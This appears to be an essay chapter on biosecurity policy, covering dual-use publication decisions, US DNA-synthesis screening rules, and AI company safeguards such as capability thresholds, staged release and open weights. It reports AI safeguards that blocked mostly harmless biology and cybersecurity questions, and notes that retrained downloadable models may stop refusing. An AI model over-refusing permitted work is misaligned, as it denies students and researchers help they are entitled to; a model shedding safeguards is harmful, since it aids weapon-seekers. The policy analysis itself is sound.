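A published finding is permanently available to everyone, unlike materials that can be locked in a freezer. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the first major American attempt to deal with this problem. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to spread. It wanted the local committees that had overseen gene-splicing since the 1970s to do most of the reviewing, and scientists and journals to keep making the decisions about publication.

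The Fink report had no legal force. Most of the outcomes in the 2026 policy closely resemble those on the Fink committee's list, but the committee had proposed that scientists discuss experiments that now lose their federal funding.

The committee also proposed a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The board can advise researchers, journals and agencies, but it cannot forbid anyone to publish.

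#### The 1918 influenza

The board faced its first real test within months of its first meeting. In October 2005 one team published the last part of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus in *Nature*, and another described in *Science* how it had reconstructed the virus. Shortly before publication, health officials had asked the board to review the work, and its members agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote afterwards that he would have published even if the board had voted no, unless the government had classified the research.

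Kurzweil and Joy, who had disagreed about relinquishment, jointly attacked the decision in *The New York Times*. They called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" and likened it to publishing the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought the virus would be easier to make than an atomic bomb and could kill more people if released. They wanted scientists to share such data only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances, and they called for a programme to defend against new viruses on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

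The Nobel-winning biologist Phillip Sharp defended the publication in *Science* as right for both national security and public health. If scientists knew which features had made the virus so deadly, they could recognise a dangerous new strain sooner and develop better drugs and vaccines. Many laboratories needed the data, because nobody knew in advance which one would make the useful discovery. Defenders also pointed out that many people had some immunity, because descendants of the virus had circulated for decades after 1918, and that existing drugs worked against the virus in tests on mice.

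Publishing a genome sequence is less like publishing a bomb design than Kurzweil and Joy suggested, because the sequence does not include the practical skill that Vogel found so important. But that skill can spread over time, and nobody can withdraw a published sequence if it does. Since withheld data can still be published later, there is reason to delay publication in doubtful cases, though this does not determine how long the delay should last.

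Nobody is known to have misused the genome in the 21 years since its publication. This rules out only a yearly chance of misuse above about 13%, by the method used earlier for quiet periods. The worst fears of 2005 have not come true so far, but the record cannot show that publication was safe. The US government has become more cautious. Its 2026 policy bars federal funding for bringing back extinct pathogens, of which the 1918 virus is the best-known example.

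#### A middle course

The advisory board's hardest case came in 2011, when two teams wanted to publish experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board first recommended that the journals leave out important details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it voted unanimously to support publishing one and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other. It had hoped that health researchers could receive the details privately, but officials had found no workable way to arrange this, so in practice the details had to be either published or withheld from everyone.

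A newer case suggests an intermediate option is possible. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had found weaknesses in the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. They had first worked with suppliers on a fix, then deposited the sensitive data with an independent organisation that decides which applicants may see it. This arrangement suits findings that few people need, but it would be less practical for something like the genome of a common pathogen, which thousands of laboratories might use.

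Journals have very rarely rejected a paper on security grounds, so review has probably had little direct effect on what people can read. It may have had more influence on which experiments scientists propose, but nobody has a good way to count any experiments it prevented.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it from a digital sequence. The company can check the order and whether the customer is a genuine laboratory. These checks give governments a way to control access that they lack for information, because someone who has read a paper still has to obtain the physical material. They also cover a weakness in the pathogen rules, which were written for samples stored in freezers.

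AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* traces federal policy back to 2010, when the health department issued its first comprehensive guidance. The rules have become stricter since, though not steadily:

| Year | What the US government did | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Advised suppliers to screen orders and customers | Nobody |
| 2023 | Revised the advice | Nobody |
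| 2024 | Told federally funded life scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen | Recipients of federal funds |
| 2025 | Ordered a replacement for the 2024 rules | Unclear |
| 2026 | Added official testing of screening, reporting duties and penalties | Recipients of federal funds and their suppliers |

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the path after the 2025 order "uncertain". The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In the meantime, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists American DNA manufacturers among the other signatories. The signatories warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons from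 people who wanted them. Screening appeals to the AI companies because it would still work if their own safeguards failed.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules for buying synthetic DNA. Anyone with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who violates the rules can lose all federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government is phasing in the rules, which will apply in full from October 2027.

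Private laboratories, companies and individuals are outside the policy unless their supplier chooses to screen everyone. The lone actors whom Joy and Rees feared are unlikely to have federal grants, so the policy's direct effect on them depends heavily on that choice. Many large suppliers already screen all orders voluntarily, and certification may make it simpler to treat all customers alike. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market, which would also stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

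Experts cautiously welcomed the policy. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026), the bioengineer Drew Endy considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but expected it to give university safety officers a lot of extra work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

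American rules can also affect other countries. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. That could spread the practice faster than a treaty, which would need many governments to agree. The paper also describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

There is no public count of attacks that screening has prevented. Screening may deter people who never place an order, and suppliers have good reasons to keep quiet about suspicious orders. Researchers can, however, test whether suppliers catch the orders they should. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should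 recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate buyers should notice little extra cost or delay.

Reaching 80% coverage could stop fewer than 80% of attackers, since a determined person would look for the remaining suppliers. Covering the last few suppliers could add more safety than all the earlier improvements. To make lax suppliers harder to find, Monrad and colleagues also want the public to have too little information to identify them. That is sensible, but it makes the system harder for outsiders to evaluate, and such secrets tend to leak.

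### AI models

AI companies control access to advice that might partly make up for a would-be attacker's lack of teachers and colleagues. Most use a *capability threshold*. The company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests each new model for them, and adds safeguards if it finds them or cannot rule them out. The purpose is to decide before there is a finished product and commercial pressure to release it.

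Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had several of the same weaknesses as the earlier Mythos 5.1, which limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. The company released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models.

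In November Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, pointed to a related difficulty, Anthropic's dependence on "human-intensive evaluations". Anthropic released four leading models between June and November 2026, which left little time for a careful laboratory trial of each.

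The November judgement is also less relevant to lone actors. The MCNAIR review describes CB-2 as covering a well-resourced team that would otherwise need extremely specialised experts. A lone actor would be more likely to attempt something known, which falls under CB-1, and Anthropic already treats its models as having passed that threshold, partly as a precaution. This treatment does not show that a beginner could make a weapon with a model's help, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no such effect for the models of mid-2025.

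A threshold should also correspond to some amount of harm, or nobody can tell how much the safeguards should cost. Righetti calculated that a model that passed both of his tests would cause about $100 billion in expected damage a year, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's rules. Few thresholds are so explicitly linked to a risk estimate.

#### Releasing a model in stages

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can still release the model to some people. OpenAI tried an early form of *staged release* in 2019, when it published increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months while looking for signs of misuse. It found little misuse, and many researchers thought the caution had been unnecessary, though the delay did little damage.

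Anthropic now varies a model's safeguards instead of its size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June 2026 launch of one model under two names. Everyone could use Fable, which passed questions on certain topics to an older, less capable model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos, with some of these safeguards removed. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

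Verified access works much like the pathogen rules, since a scientist has to show a legitimate purpose before getting the tool. It has the same weakness with insiders, because confirming that somebody works at a laboratory doesn't establish what they intend to do. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported. The company therefore still has to monitor the accounts of people it has verified.

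Safeguards also stop harmless work. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, though on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the blocked questions had been harmless. For two months, then, many students and biologists received worse answers without any clear gain in safety, and virologists without verified access still do.

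In cybersecurity, restrictions on AI models often hurt defenders most, because someone who asks how to exploit a flaw may have to fix it. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 in this area while it worked on reducing false alarms. Such a margin can cause harm. If the researchers who studied the PHP flaws had been unable to use a capable model, attackers might have worked out how to exploit those flaws first.

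#### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, so the developer cannot see what people ask, suspend a user or recall the model. Users can also retrain their copy, after which it may no longer refuse dangerous requests.

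Restrictions on hosted models can therefore delay access to an ability only until a downloadable model catches up. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated this delay at six to seven months in cybersecurity, and in December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated it at about three months overall.

With a lag of three months, today's best downloadable model would be roughly level with the closed models of early September, when Anthropic was already applying its expanded biological safeguards. The overall lag is a poor measure of the lag in biology, so the downloadable model may or may not have the abilities those safeguards were meant to restrict. But it would be unwise to plan on a gap of several years.

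A delay of a few months is more useful in cybersecurity than against pandemics because defenders can do more with the time. Half a year is enough to repair many software flaws, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, even though scientists had an actual virus to work on. The main defences against pandemics need years of preparation, which has to begin before a capable model appears.

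Developers can partly address this by filtering a model's training data before they release it. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed hazardous biology from the data used to train a small model. The model remained poor at the subject even after substantial retraining, and lost little ability elsewhere. Filtering is closer to the pathogen rules than training a model to refuse is, because the copy that people download lacks the dangerous knowledge. It is less certain to work for a model that can look things up or work out the answer, and it would require every leading developer to cooperate, including those in China.

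### The case for openness

Releasing AI models openly has large benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to anyone. Scientists can examine and modify it in ways a hosted service does not allow, which matters for safety research and medicine. Researchers in poor countries can use it without a credit card or an American company's approval. Open release also prevents a few companies from deciding who may use the most powerful tools. Brin had a similar worry about a few people controlling surveillance.

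Supporters of open models argue that people should judge a release by the danger it adds, not by everything a bad actor might do with it. They say that withholding a model achieves almost nothing if the same help is available from textbooks or a model already public. The US Commerce Department took a similar view in July 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government watch for signs of danger instead.

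That reasoning was stronger in 2024, when no public model helped a novice much. It is weakest for the first downloadable model to cross a threshold, because nothing equivalent is available to compare it with. Its developer faces the same choice as the editors who published the 1918 genome, and cannot undo a release. A company could reasonably publish most models immediately and delay only a model that its tests showed to be well ahead of everything already available. Some users would then get access a few months later.

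Verified access to hosted models is a compromise, but it favours people who are easy to verify. A large drug company can fill in the forms and wait for approval. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for him. A doctor at a small clinic abroad may be the first to see a new disease but have no institution that an American company recognises.
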